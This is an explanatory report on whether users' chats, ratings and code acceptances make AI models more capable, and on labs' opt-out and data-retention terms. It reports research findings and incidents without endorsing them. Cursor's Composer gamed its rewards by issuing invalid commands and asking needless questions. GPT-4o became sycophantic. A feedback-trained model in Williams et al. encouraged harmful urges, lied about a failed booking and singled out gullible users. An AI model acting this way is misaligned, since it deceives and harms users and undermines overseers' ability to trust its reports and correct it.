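Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the fault lies partly in the scoring. They put 2,000 deliberate errors into good replies, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and asked models to improve the replies. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors unaided and 96% after reading a simulated complaint, while Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. With 1,000 real complaints, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But a judge model often chose the wrong reply when shown two revisions, of which only the one guided by the complaint had fixed the problem. With real complaints, it picked the corrected reply in 34% of such pairs from Gemini and 54% from Qwen. Tests that rely on AI judges, as Liu's did, could therefore miss real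 improvements.

This answers only part of the objection. For the real conversations, "fixed" meant that a model judged the new reply to have dealt with the complaint, which favours replies written with access to that complaint. People who checked a sample of those verdicts agreed with them only a little more often than chance. The team tested only whether a complaint helps a model revise one reply, not whether training on complaints produces a better model. Complaints clearly contain information, but the experiments gave different results for how much of it models learn in training.

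### From small models to frontier models

The models trained in these experiments have at most eight billion parameters and are far weaker than today's chatbots. Small models are useful for testing whether a method can work, because a university team can afford to train one repeatedly, leaving out a different component each time, but they are weak evidence of how much a frontier lab would gain.

Complaints may help current models less. A strong model fixes more of its own errors, so a complaint helps it less. In Don-Yehiya's test with real complaints, they raised Gemini's rate by 19 points and Qwen's by 27. The WildChat complaints were about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may no longer have many of those faults. A lab may already have corrected the rest with data from experts.

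It is still reasonable to think that chats can help a frontier model. Kleine Buening and his co-authors think their method works best when a model is good at understanding what a user's next message implies about its last reply, which should favour larger models. A lab can also train on reactions to its own current model, whereas academics must use old conversations with someone else's. And a lab can discard 97% of its chats and still have a vast number left. But these experiments don't show how much a frontier model would gain, let alone how much one more person's chats would add.

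### Learning from the code that people keep

Programmers give a coding tool positive feedback without meaning to when they press the Tab key to accept a line it suggests. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a simple way to record this. In its open-source system, a plug-in reports "accepted" when the user presses Tab, and "not accepted" if ten seconds pass or the user starts editing something else. The training program uses these reports directly as rewards, without a reward model. This kind of training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and the others less likely.

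The company behind the coding tool Cursor has done this with paying customers and a commercial model. Its engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they first trained Tab, which suggests code as people type, on users' reactions. They say this was "highly effective" but give no figures. They then did the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. They release a version, collect billions of tokens from people's use of it, and convert what those people did next into rewards. They then update the model, test it for new faults, and release it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so the reactions they train on concern the current model or one very close to it.

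In a live comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest and the company measured them itself, but they come from real users, and code that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. This is the clearest disclosed case of ordinary use making a model more capable.

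Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work, a problem engineers call reward hacking. Composer issues commands, such as one to read a file, and the engineers had been discarding any example with an invalid command. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

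Labs can improve models without relying on users' reactions, even for code. GitHub engineers improved the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by building an automatic grader and running it on unlabelled code samples.

### When thumbs-up made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI has said less about its own training, but it had to explain a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

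OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and the ratings were one likely cause among several, since the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past chats.

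Users also helped the update pass its tests. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. If people tend to reward flattery, a trial that counts their ratings will not reveal that a model flatters them.

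By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also confirmed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are among the signals it uses to shape its models. So at least some of what free users give OpenAI reaches training, although the company does not say how much difference it makes.

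### Whether user data makes models safer

Labs say that releasing models to the public helps make them safer. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI writes that "real-world use helps us spot problems". The claim has some merit, because engineers can turn each failure they notice into a test or a training example. Chats that a company keeps to detect misuse can also help with safety, even if nobody trains on them.

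The GPT-4o case partly supports the claim. Two days of public use exposed sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company then added checks for it to its release process. But users had to encounter the flattery before OpenAI withdrew the update, and training the model to win their approval, using their ratings, had probably helped to produce it.

Labs can also use chat logs to test models, without rewarding them for users' approval. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's side. This simulated user revealed its requirements gradually and phrased them less neatly than a chatbot playing the user. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on coding and mathematics problems with the simulated user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the part. A lab that finds such a weakness can fix it,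 though this would make the model more capable as much as safer.

The danger comes from training models for approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this before the GPT-4o update in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a version of Llama that its makers had trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained it on the ratings and repeated the process. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging these urges.

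In another setting, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Williams and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better. In the flight setting, though, this stopped the lies but the model still steered people away from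 booking, which is harder to notice. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be open to manipulation, so the experiments show what can happen when some people reward bad replies, not how many real people do. Liu and colleagues found some evidence on that in real chats, where requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users congratulated a model for agreeing to something it should have refused.

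Meta's experiment with hearts shows a milder version of the effect in real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, and tried each on at least a million prompts from the public. The version with a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When pushed too far, the training led the model to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly when the weight was small. The heart predictor also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom give them hearts.

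A company has commercial reasons to accept some of this. Among new users of Meta AI, a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why a lab that wants users to return might train for their approval even if that doesn't make its models more capable.

People can also thank a model for work that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models serve simulated customers by day and trained them each night on the tasks that appeared to have gone well. In an online shop, models trained on tasks they had actually completed raised their score from 13 to about 62 within a week. Kongsilp then used a program that judged success from the customers' reactions. In three of five runs, the model collapsed after the first night because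 the program had counted "thank you so much for trying" as a sign of success.

A better program, which waited for a clear verdict, mostly avoided that mistake, except when the customers themselves did not know what had happened. In a customer-service test, the agent had to change records that customers never saw. They thanked it sincerely even when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations that the program chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Misplaced thanks did not cause all of that drop, because models trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%. The mother who gave a thumbs-up to the almond butter also did not know that anything was wrong until she reread Thursday's lunch.

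User feedback can help a lab correct faults that people notice, such as a bad lunch plan or code that doesn't run. But critics of the AI race are most afraid of systems whose mistakes or deceptions people cannot detect, and a satisfied user's rating is no evidence that such a system is safe.

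## How much one more user's data is worth

A billion people's conversations could be worth a great deal to an AI lab even if it would never notice the loss of one person's. The fact that labs can learn from chats therefore doesn't show how much any one free user's chats matter.

### Total, average and marginal value

The total value of user data is what a lab would lose if it had none. The average value is that total divided by the number of users. The marginal value is how much of the total the lab would lose if one user left. The marginal value is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to quit, because the lab keeps everyone else's data either way.

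Marginal value is usually lower than average value because most new examples repeat what earlier ones have already taught the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value V of the data from n users grows like this, where c is a constant:

V = c × n^0.1

The value of one more user is the slope of this curve:

dV/dn = 0.1 × c × n^−0.9 = 0.1 × V/n

V/n is the average value per user, so one more user adds a tenth of that. If a billion users' chats were worth $10 billion a year to a lab, the average would be $10, but the lab would lose only about $1 a year if one user left. The first million users would account for half of the $10 billion.

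A lab can also lose a large group of users without losing much of the value of its data. The table compares the illustrative curve with a steeper one, in which value grows in proportion to the square root of the number of users.

| Share of users who leave | Value lost if it grows as n^0.1 | Value lost if it grows as n^0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 90% | 21% | 68% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |

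Critics of the race care more about time than about dollars. Suppose that all of a lab's user data brought its next model forward by 30 days (again an invented figure). On the flatter curve, losing 10% of users would delay the model by about seven and a half hours, and losing one user out of a billion by about a quarter of a millisecond.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much their models improve with each addition of data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) assumes that more data always improves a system and that each addition eventually helps less than the one before. Under that assumption, early data could still become more useful as it accumulates. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) tries four formulas for predicting how a model improves with more data. All of them flatten out, but two approach a ceiling, while the other two, a power law and a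 logarithm, keep rising slowly. If a lab's model were close to a ceiling, losing one user's data would make practically no difference to it.

The calculation also assumes that every user's data is worth the same. If the 10% who left were mostly scientists and engineers, the lab could lose much more than 1%. The loss could also be smaller, because a lab may have more chats than it can use. Kleine Buening and his co-authors got their best results after filtering a large collection down to about 3%. A lab that selects this strictly never trains on most people's chats, and if it lost a chat it would have chosen, it could use the next best one.

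### Evidence from web search

Economists have measured the value of user data most carefully in web search. Search engines use people's clicks to improve the ranking of results for later users, so researchers can compare the quality of results for a query after ten searches and after ten thousand.

Even if data matters a great deal at first, a new company might soon collect enough. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) raised this possibility and examined it by following queries that were new to two large search engines. The share of people who clicked on the top result rose as a query was repeated, but more and more slowly.

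In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) experimentally varied how much user data Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, could use. They chose 5,000 queries, ranging from very popular ones to those that people in their data searched for about once a week. Cliqz answered each query with the same algorithm but twelve different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it. For about 500 of the queries, people rated the results without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

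Quality stopped improving for popular queries once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, but for rare queries it was still improving at 100%. Raters liked Cliqz's results for popular queries about as much as Google's, but its results for rare ones were much worse, and rare queries made up 74% of the traffic. The experiment probably understates the value of data, because with fewer clicks Cliqz would also have had less data for tuning its algorithm. But Cliqz was tiny, so its need for more data is only weak evidence about a company with a billion users.

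Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is a better comparison because it already has a lot of data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal records to estimate how results for new queries improve as more people search for them. Each doubling of searches raised the share of people who clicked on the top result by roughly the same amount. The part of their curve that depends on data grows as the number of searches to the power 0.054, so it is even flatter than in the example above, where the power was 0.1.

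On that curve, the eleventh search for a query improves its results nearly 700 times as much as the 10,001st. But fewer people benefit from better results for a rare query. If a query with 10,000 past searches also gets a thousand times as many future searches as one with 10, an extra search for either does about the same amount of good overall.

Google has about eight times Bing's share of US desktop searches, but Allcott and his co-authors estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation, sharing the data left Google's market share at 88.9%, partly because most people would never notice that Bing had improved. They consider this the most speculative part of their work because it assumes that queries with a long history behave like new ones.

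In a September 2025 ruling on how to restore competition in search, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) put more weight on data. It called the amount of data Google collects a cornerstone of its success and ordered Google to share some of its click data with competitors. One of Google's ranking systems used 13 months of clicks and queries, as much as Bing would collect in more than 17 years. In a sample of 3.7 million phrases searched for during one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The court accepted that user data has diminishing returns, but found that nobody had established the point at which they begin.

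The ruling and the economists' estimate both imply that more data keeps improving search results, especially for rare queries. They differ mainly on whether the improvement is large enough to change which search engine people use. Neither gives much reason to think that losing one person's clicks would noticeably hurt Google.

The court also described a way to use less data. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier models, and RankEmbed produced better results. It was particularly good at rare queries, because it could match a query to a relevant page even when the page did not contain the words the user had typed.

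### Learning about one person and learning for everyone

If ChatGPT remembers that the woman's daughter is allergic to nuts, it can plan better lunches for her next week, but no other user benefits. If OpenAI uses the same chat to train a model that is better at keeping track of allergies, everyone who plans a meal with it may benefit. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) calls these within-user and across-user learning. It explains that data creates a network effect, an advantage that grows with the number of users, only when learning from some users improves the service for others.

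For someone worried about the AI race, learning across users matters more than personal memory, because it could make a model more capable using one person's chats. Personal memory mostly gives that person a reason to keep using the same product.

But the two kinds of learning can support each other. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied records from Yahoo's search engine and found that having more data about each user made learning across users more efficient. A click is easier to interpret when the company knows what the person searched for before. A chatbot company may also learn more from a complaint if it knows what that user usually likes, so a regular user's next chat could be worth more than a new user's. The researchers warn that studies that ignore this interaction may underestimate the advantage of having a lot of data.

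Learning across users also works best when people want similar things. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of a news site, found that a larger user base made recommendations more engaging only for readers with close to average tastes. Data about a reader's own habits was much more useful than data about everyone, though its benefits also diminished quickly.

In economic models of across-user learning, a company that attracts more customers gets more data, improves its product and then attracts still more customers. This cycle can keep it ahead for a long time. Klein and his co-authors describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which the cycle reduces innovation. Challengers lack data, so it costs them more to improve their products, and investors stay away. The leader knows this, so it can put in less effort too.

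If that happened in AI, giving data to the leading lab could slow the race, and giving it to a struggling lab could speed the race up by keeping another competitor in business. There is little sign of this so far. The court described the market for generative AI products as highly competitive, and it found that Google's chatbot had no distinct advantage on technical tests even though Google had by far the most search data.

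### Evidence from language models

The lawyers who brought the case against Google also wanted it to share the user data it used to train its Gemini models. The court refused because the lawyers had not shown that more search data made Google's AI products better. Google had considered using click data in pre-training but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. According to testimony the court cited, Microsoft and OpenAI did not pre-train on such data either. Google did use some search data to post-train a model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but the lawyers did not establish how much data it used or how much difference the data made.

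The ruling doesn't settle how much chats are worth to a lab, though, because a user may explain in a chat exactly what was wrong with a reply, whereas a click shows which web page someone found interesting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested conversation data more directly, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site that publicly ranks models by having people compare their replies. The aim was to estimate how much a company might gain in the ranking by having more of the site's data than its competitors. The researchers trained three versions of a model with the same settings and amount of data, but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version's replies to a set of difficult requests with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model.

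| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training data from 0% to 30% increased the win rate by 6.4 percentage points for every ten points added. Raising it from 30% to 70% increased the win rate by only 1.8 points for every ten. This looks like diminishing returns, but three versions are too few to show the shape of the curve, and the added data replaced other training data that may have been useful.

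The improvement was also narrow. The test requests resembled those that people make on Chatbot Arena, and the gains did not carry over to broader tests. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to do well on one leaderboard without becoming better in general. If ordinary chats work the same way, they could help a lab please its users, and so make money, without bringing it much closer to the powerful systems that critics fear. But this was a small experiment on one kind of data, and it did not test whether a frontier lab could get broader gains by choosing its chats more carefully.

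The value of a new user's chats also depends on how long old chats stay useful. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) estimates that text loses about half its value for predicting the next word in seven to eight years. If a lab can keep chats for that long, it will have a large collection that is still useful, and one more user adds little. Users' reactions to a particular model probably go out of date much sooner, because the next model makes different mistakes. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of reactions, which depends more on how many users it has this month than on how many it has ever had.

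### Whose data may be worth more

Some users supply data that a lab has very little of. Suppose a lab has chats from 100 million speakers of one language and a thousand speakers of another, and the model's ability in each language separately follows the n^0.1 curve. One more speaker of the smaller language would then improve the model's ability in that language about 30,000 times as much as one more speaker of the larger language would improve its ability in the larger one. The real difference would be smaller, because models transfer much of what they learn between languages. Few people would benefit, and critics of the AI race are unlikely to worry about better replies in a rare language.

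A chip designer who explains why a proposed circuit would overheat gives a lab something that most of its users could not. Vincent expects exceptions like this. If a lab has only a handful of such corrections, each new one adds more than it would if the lab had many. But many experts use chatbots through their employers, and OpenAI does not train on content from its business plans. The exception therefore applies mainly to experts who use personal accounts for work.

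Long agent tasks may be the most important exception. An agent upgrading a company's payment system might spend several hours reading hundreds of files, running tests, and making and fixing mistakes. The web has plenty of finished code but few records of that process, and a lab can't easily invent a believable company with ten years of untidy software. Each task is also different, so another record is less likely to repeat what the lab already has. But these records can be hard to learn from. If the upgrade fails after 400 steps, the user may say only that it doesn't work, and the lab must figure out which step was wrong.

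An unusual request doesn't necessarily give a lab unusual data. Nick Turley of OpenAI told the court that a little more than half of what people want to do in ChatGPT relies on uncommon queries. Perhaps nobody else has asked for exactly the lunches the woman wanted. But the model failed at a common skill, keeping to a condition that someone stated earlier, and millions of other chats can teach it that skill.

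### What companies pay for data

Labs rarely need to buy chats from ordinary users, because they train on free users' chats by default. As a result, there is seldom a price to show roughly what one more user's data is worth to them. They have made some offers for data from software developers, who use models through an API, which connects a model to other software. In 2025, OpenAI gave some developers free tokens each day if they let it train on what they sent. Google's terms for the Gemini API at that time let it use unpaid requests to improve its products, but not paid ones.

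These offers show that both companies were willing to give something up for data. They don't show how much the data was worth to the companies, because free access also attracts developers who may pay later, and because serving the tokens costs a company less than it would charge for them. Developers' requests may also be worth more than casual chats.

SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor is the largest deal in which usage data may have played a part. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, and in April 2026 it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX may have wanted the data because Cursor had already shown that it could improve its model by training on programmers' reactions.

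Cursor gave a different reason when the purchase was completed in August. Cursor (2026) said the partnership had begun as a way to speed up its model training, and that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger and cheaper models. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* similarly describes a trade in which Cursor got computing power and xAI, which had lost dozens of engineers and data staff, got talent.

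Other accounts of SpaceX's purchase of Cursor do mention data. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) says SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its distribution and its "data flywheel", the cycle in which use improves the product and a better product attracts more use. Pokee's *SpaceX buys Cursor maker Anysphere for $60 billion*, a newsletter from an AI company, reports that SpaceX's own stock-market filing described Cursor's view of developers' behaviour as a goldmine for training. If that is accurate, usage data was a stated reason for the deal, but a newsletter's paraphrase is weak evidence of what the filing says.

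Even if SpaceX did want the data, the $60 billion price does not show what the data was worth. PitchBook reports that Cursor was already raising money at a $50 billion valuation, and attributes the other $10 billion to a premium for making sure that its model training succeeded. SpaceX also got a business whose annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of April, according to The Decoder. And it was buying the data from all of Cursor's users at once, when its own models were behind its competitors'. A lab in that position may pay a lot for all that coding data and still have no reason to care whether one programmer opts out.

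### What a lab could use instead

A chat's value to a lab also depends on how much it would cost to replace. If a contractor could write an equally useful example for 50 cents, losing the chat would cost the lab no more than 50 cents. This supports Long's argument that well-funded labs do not depend on their customers, but only for data that the labs could buy instead.

According to Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, post-training in 2025 relied mainly on material from experts and paid annotators, such as model answers, rankings and questions with known answers. Labs pay for this material even though they have so many free chats, which suggests that chats cannot replace it. But annotators may not be able to replace users either, because people who are paid to think of questions may not ask what users would.

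Jin's team measured how varied the requests in different collections were, with higher scores meaning more variety. Real chats from WildChat scored 0.865, while HH-RLHF, for which paid workers made up the requests, scored 0.751. HelpSteer2, which also has paid ratings, scored 0.848, but most of its requests came from ChatGPT users who had shared their conversations. So a lab may be able to buy ratings more easily than variety. It doesn't need everyone's chats to get that variety, though, because a sample of a few million people would probably include nearly every common kind of request.

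*Synthetic data.* A lab can also have a model write training examples. To fix the almond butter mistake, the lab could generate thousands of meal plans for people with different allergies and have another model check each ingredient. Jin's team used a partly synthetic method that relied mainly on users' requests and did not require them to complain or rate anything. For each real request, the model wrote 64 replies, and a reward model chose the best and worst for training, taking into account what the user seemed to like. The resulting model had a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than all of the team's baselines.

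A company can also use what a competitor has learned from its users. Klein and his co-authors mention an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that got some of its search suggestions from the market leader. When the researchers cut off this source, people clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. Similarly, an AI lab can train a model on the replies of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Withholding data from one lab may therefore have less effect if that lab can learn from a competitor's model, and data that users give to one lab may also help its competitors.

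Problems whose answers a program can check are especially important for the AI race, because some of the abilities that critics fear are easy to check this way. A program can detect whether an AI has broken into a test computer or made another model train faster, so no user has to rate the attempt. Free users' chats about lunches, essays and holidays add little to such abilities.

Automatic checks work less well when success depends on what someone wants. A program can confirm that a new payment system passes its tests, but not that the company's engineers will find it easy to maintain. A lab also couldn't have generated meal plans to fix the almond mistake until it knew its model made such mistakes. But the lab only needs to find out once, so when thousands of people run into the same mistake, it loses almost nothing if one of them keeps their chat private.

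## What opt-outs and privacy tiers stop, and what they leave

ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from training on their new chats by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". The setting is on by default for personal accounts, including paid Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The woman who planned the packed lunches had left it on, but even if she had turned it off, her thumbs-up would still have let OpenAI train on the chat.

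People can also withhold data by using a different privacy tier, which is a type of account or contract with its own rules on training, storage and human review. Under the strictest tier, zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. Providers offer it to business customers they approve, so hardly any free users have it.

### Paying does not end training

The table lists the main terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026. The last three rows use Anthropic's business customers as an example, and the human review entries in those rows apply to Anthropic's most capable models.

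| Account | Trains on chats by default? | If the user rates a reply | If a chat raises a safety concern | Storage | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | Yes | May train on the whole chat | May keep it after the user deletes it | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | For safety, support and legal matters, and for training unless the user opts out |
| Claude Free, Pro or Max | Yes | May train on the whole chat | May train on it for safety purposes | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | Safety review of flagged chats |
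| Gemini app, free or paid | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | May train on the last 24 hours of chats | May keep some data longer | 18 months, or 72 hours if Keep Activity is off | For safety, and for training if Keep Activity is on |
| Claude business plans | No | Keeps the chat for 5 years | Keeps it for up to 2 years | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Automated checks by default |
| Claude API | No | Keeps the data for 5 years | Keeps it for up to 2 years | Up to 30 days | Only if flagged for serious harm, or if the customer asks |
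| Claude API with zero data retention | No | Only what the customer submits | Software still checks requests as they arrive | None, but the most capable models need 30 days unless Anthropic grants an exception | Nothing stored to read |

Free and paid consumer plans share a row because the companies apply the same rules to both. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it train on the chats of both free users and subscribers unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers people with and without a Gemini subscription. Some customers expect otherwise. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of how people decide what to tell chatbots, one subscriber objected to OpenAI's training on their data "because I paid for my ChatGPT".

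AI labs don't train on organisations' data by default. OpenAI excludes data from business, Edu and Healthcare accounts and from its API, unless the customer chooses to share it. As of April 2025, Google similarly promised not to train on chats from work accounts or let human reviewers read them. Businesses probably get better terms than paying individuals because they have trade secrets to protect and lawyers who read contracts.

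GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft-owned company, shows how little price has to do with whether users' data is used for training. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained by default on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not from Business or Enterprise, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Students and teachers who get Pro for free are exempt, heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports. Programmers who pay for the same plan supply training data unless they opt out.

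Besides what a programmer types into the chat, GitHub may collect the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the project, and which suggestions the programmer accepted or changed. GitHub doesn't train on private projects that are only stored on its site. But when someone uses Copilot in a private project, GitHub may train on the parts of the code that Copilot processes, unless the person opts out. Microsoft must also honor the opt-out if GitHub passes it the data.

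GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. So a large company can get some of this data from its staff, even if its customers opt out. GitHub still wanted its customers' data because it expected that data to improve the model on a wider range of work.

### What the training switch covers

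Opting out cannot remove a chat from a model already trained on it. Training mixes the effects of all the examples together across the model's parameters, so there is no separate copy of the chat to delete. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a user's data stays in finished models and in training runs that have already begun.

The companies differ on old chats they have stored but not yet trained on. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats as well as new ones in future training. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations. To withhold earlier chats, a ChatGPT user can delete them. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except those it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. Someone who opts out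 after two years of heavy use may therefore have little control over most of what they have contributed.

ChatGPT's switch also doesn't change other settings. Voice chats have their own control. So does Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a setting called "Include environments" decides whether OpenAI may train on extra material from the user's coding environment. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only in that browser. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 guide to the switch, lists six more places to check.

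OpenAI makes a broader exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. In one of these, Daybreak, it may train on session content even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Few people will use Daybreak, but those who do are likely to produce unusual data, which is more useful to a lab than more data from everyday requests.

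For a single private conversation, people can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude. None of the three companies trains on these chats, even when the main training setting is on. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, and if the user saves it, the ordinary settings apply.

Turning off Keep Activity in Gemini stops Google from training on future chats, but those chats no longer appear in the user's history, and some connected apps stop working. In 2023, turning off training in ChatGPT also meant losing chat history. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* reports that some users left training on for this reason. They could have opted out and kept their history by filling in a form, but OpenAI put the link in a help article, and one participant said they would probably not bother with the form. ChatGPT users can now turn off training without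 losing their history.

### Ratings and safety flags

A rating can undo an opt-out at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when someone rates a reply from Claude, the company may train on the conversation and keep it for up to five years. Anthropic first separates the chat from the user's email address and other identifiers, which protects the user's privacy but doesn't reduce what a model can learn from the conversation.

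If Keep Activity is off and a user sends feedback, Google may collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them, to help it understand the feedback. If the mother had asked Gemini about a rash in the morning and rated its lunch plan in the afternoon, she could also have given Google the conversation about the rash. Trained reviewers read such material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

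GitHub appears to make no exception for ratings. It counts them as part of the interaction data it collects for training, and it excludes all interaction data from people who opt out.

Users can avoid this exception by never rating anything. They have less control over whether a company's safety systems flag a chat. Even if a user has opted out, Anthropic's terms allow it to train on flagged material to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". Its help page describes a narrower use, which includes training models for the Safeguards team that handles misuse.

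For someone worried about the AI race, these uses are quite different from ordinary training. Training a model to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack doesn't make Claude any better at writing code. "Safety research" could be broader, since it might include training Claude itself to refuse more reliably or to be more honest, but a critic of the race would probably still object less to this than to anything else a lab does with chats. A request for nut-free lunches is also unlikely to be flagged.

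Both exceptions are older than Anthropic's current policy. In an earlier version of its terms, Anthropic said it would not train on users' private material, except for feedback and chats flagged for safety review.

### How Anthropic changed its default

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on ordinary chats from people with Claude Free, Pro and Max accounts, unless they declined. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users a choice. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users in a pop-up window. After 8 October, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

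The window's design favoured agreeing to training. According to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, it had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", which Anthropic had already turned on. Users who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out. She was writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms. In *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the law firm Goldfarb warned its clients that they would have to act if they did not want Anthropic to train on their data.

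Anthropic left old chats out of training unless the user resumed them. For users who allowed training, it extended how long it could keep new and resumed chats from 30 days to five years. The longer period lets a lab use a chat from 2025 to train several later generations of models, as long as the data is still useful.

Anthropic also said in the announcement that chats would improve its systems for detecting harmful content and help future models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning". A frontier lab has therefore said that consumer chats can make its models more capable, which some defenders of free use doubt. Anthropic didn't estimate the size of the improvement. It evidently thought the data was worth some bad publicity, but since users supply the data for nothing, even a modest benefit could have been enough.

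### How many people opt out

There is no good public figure for the share of users who have turned training off. The best evidence is about whether people know they can. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) recruited 3,270 adults in June and July 2024, representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. They questioned those who used a chatbot at least once a week and, after removing careless answers, kept 906 responses. Most of these regular users did not know that companies could train on their chats, or that they could opt out.

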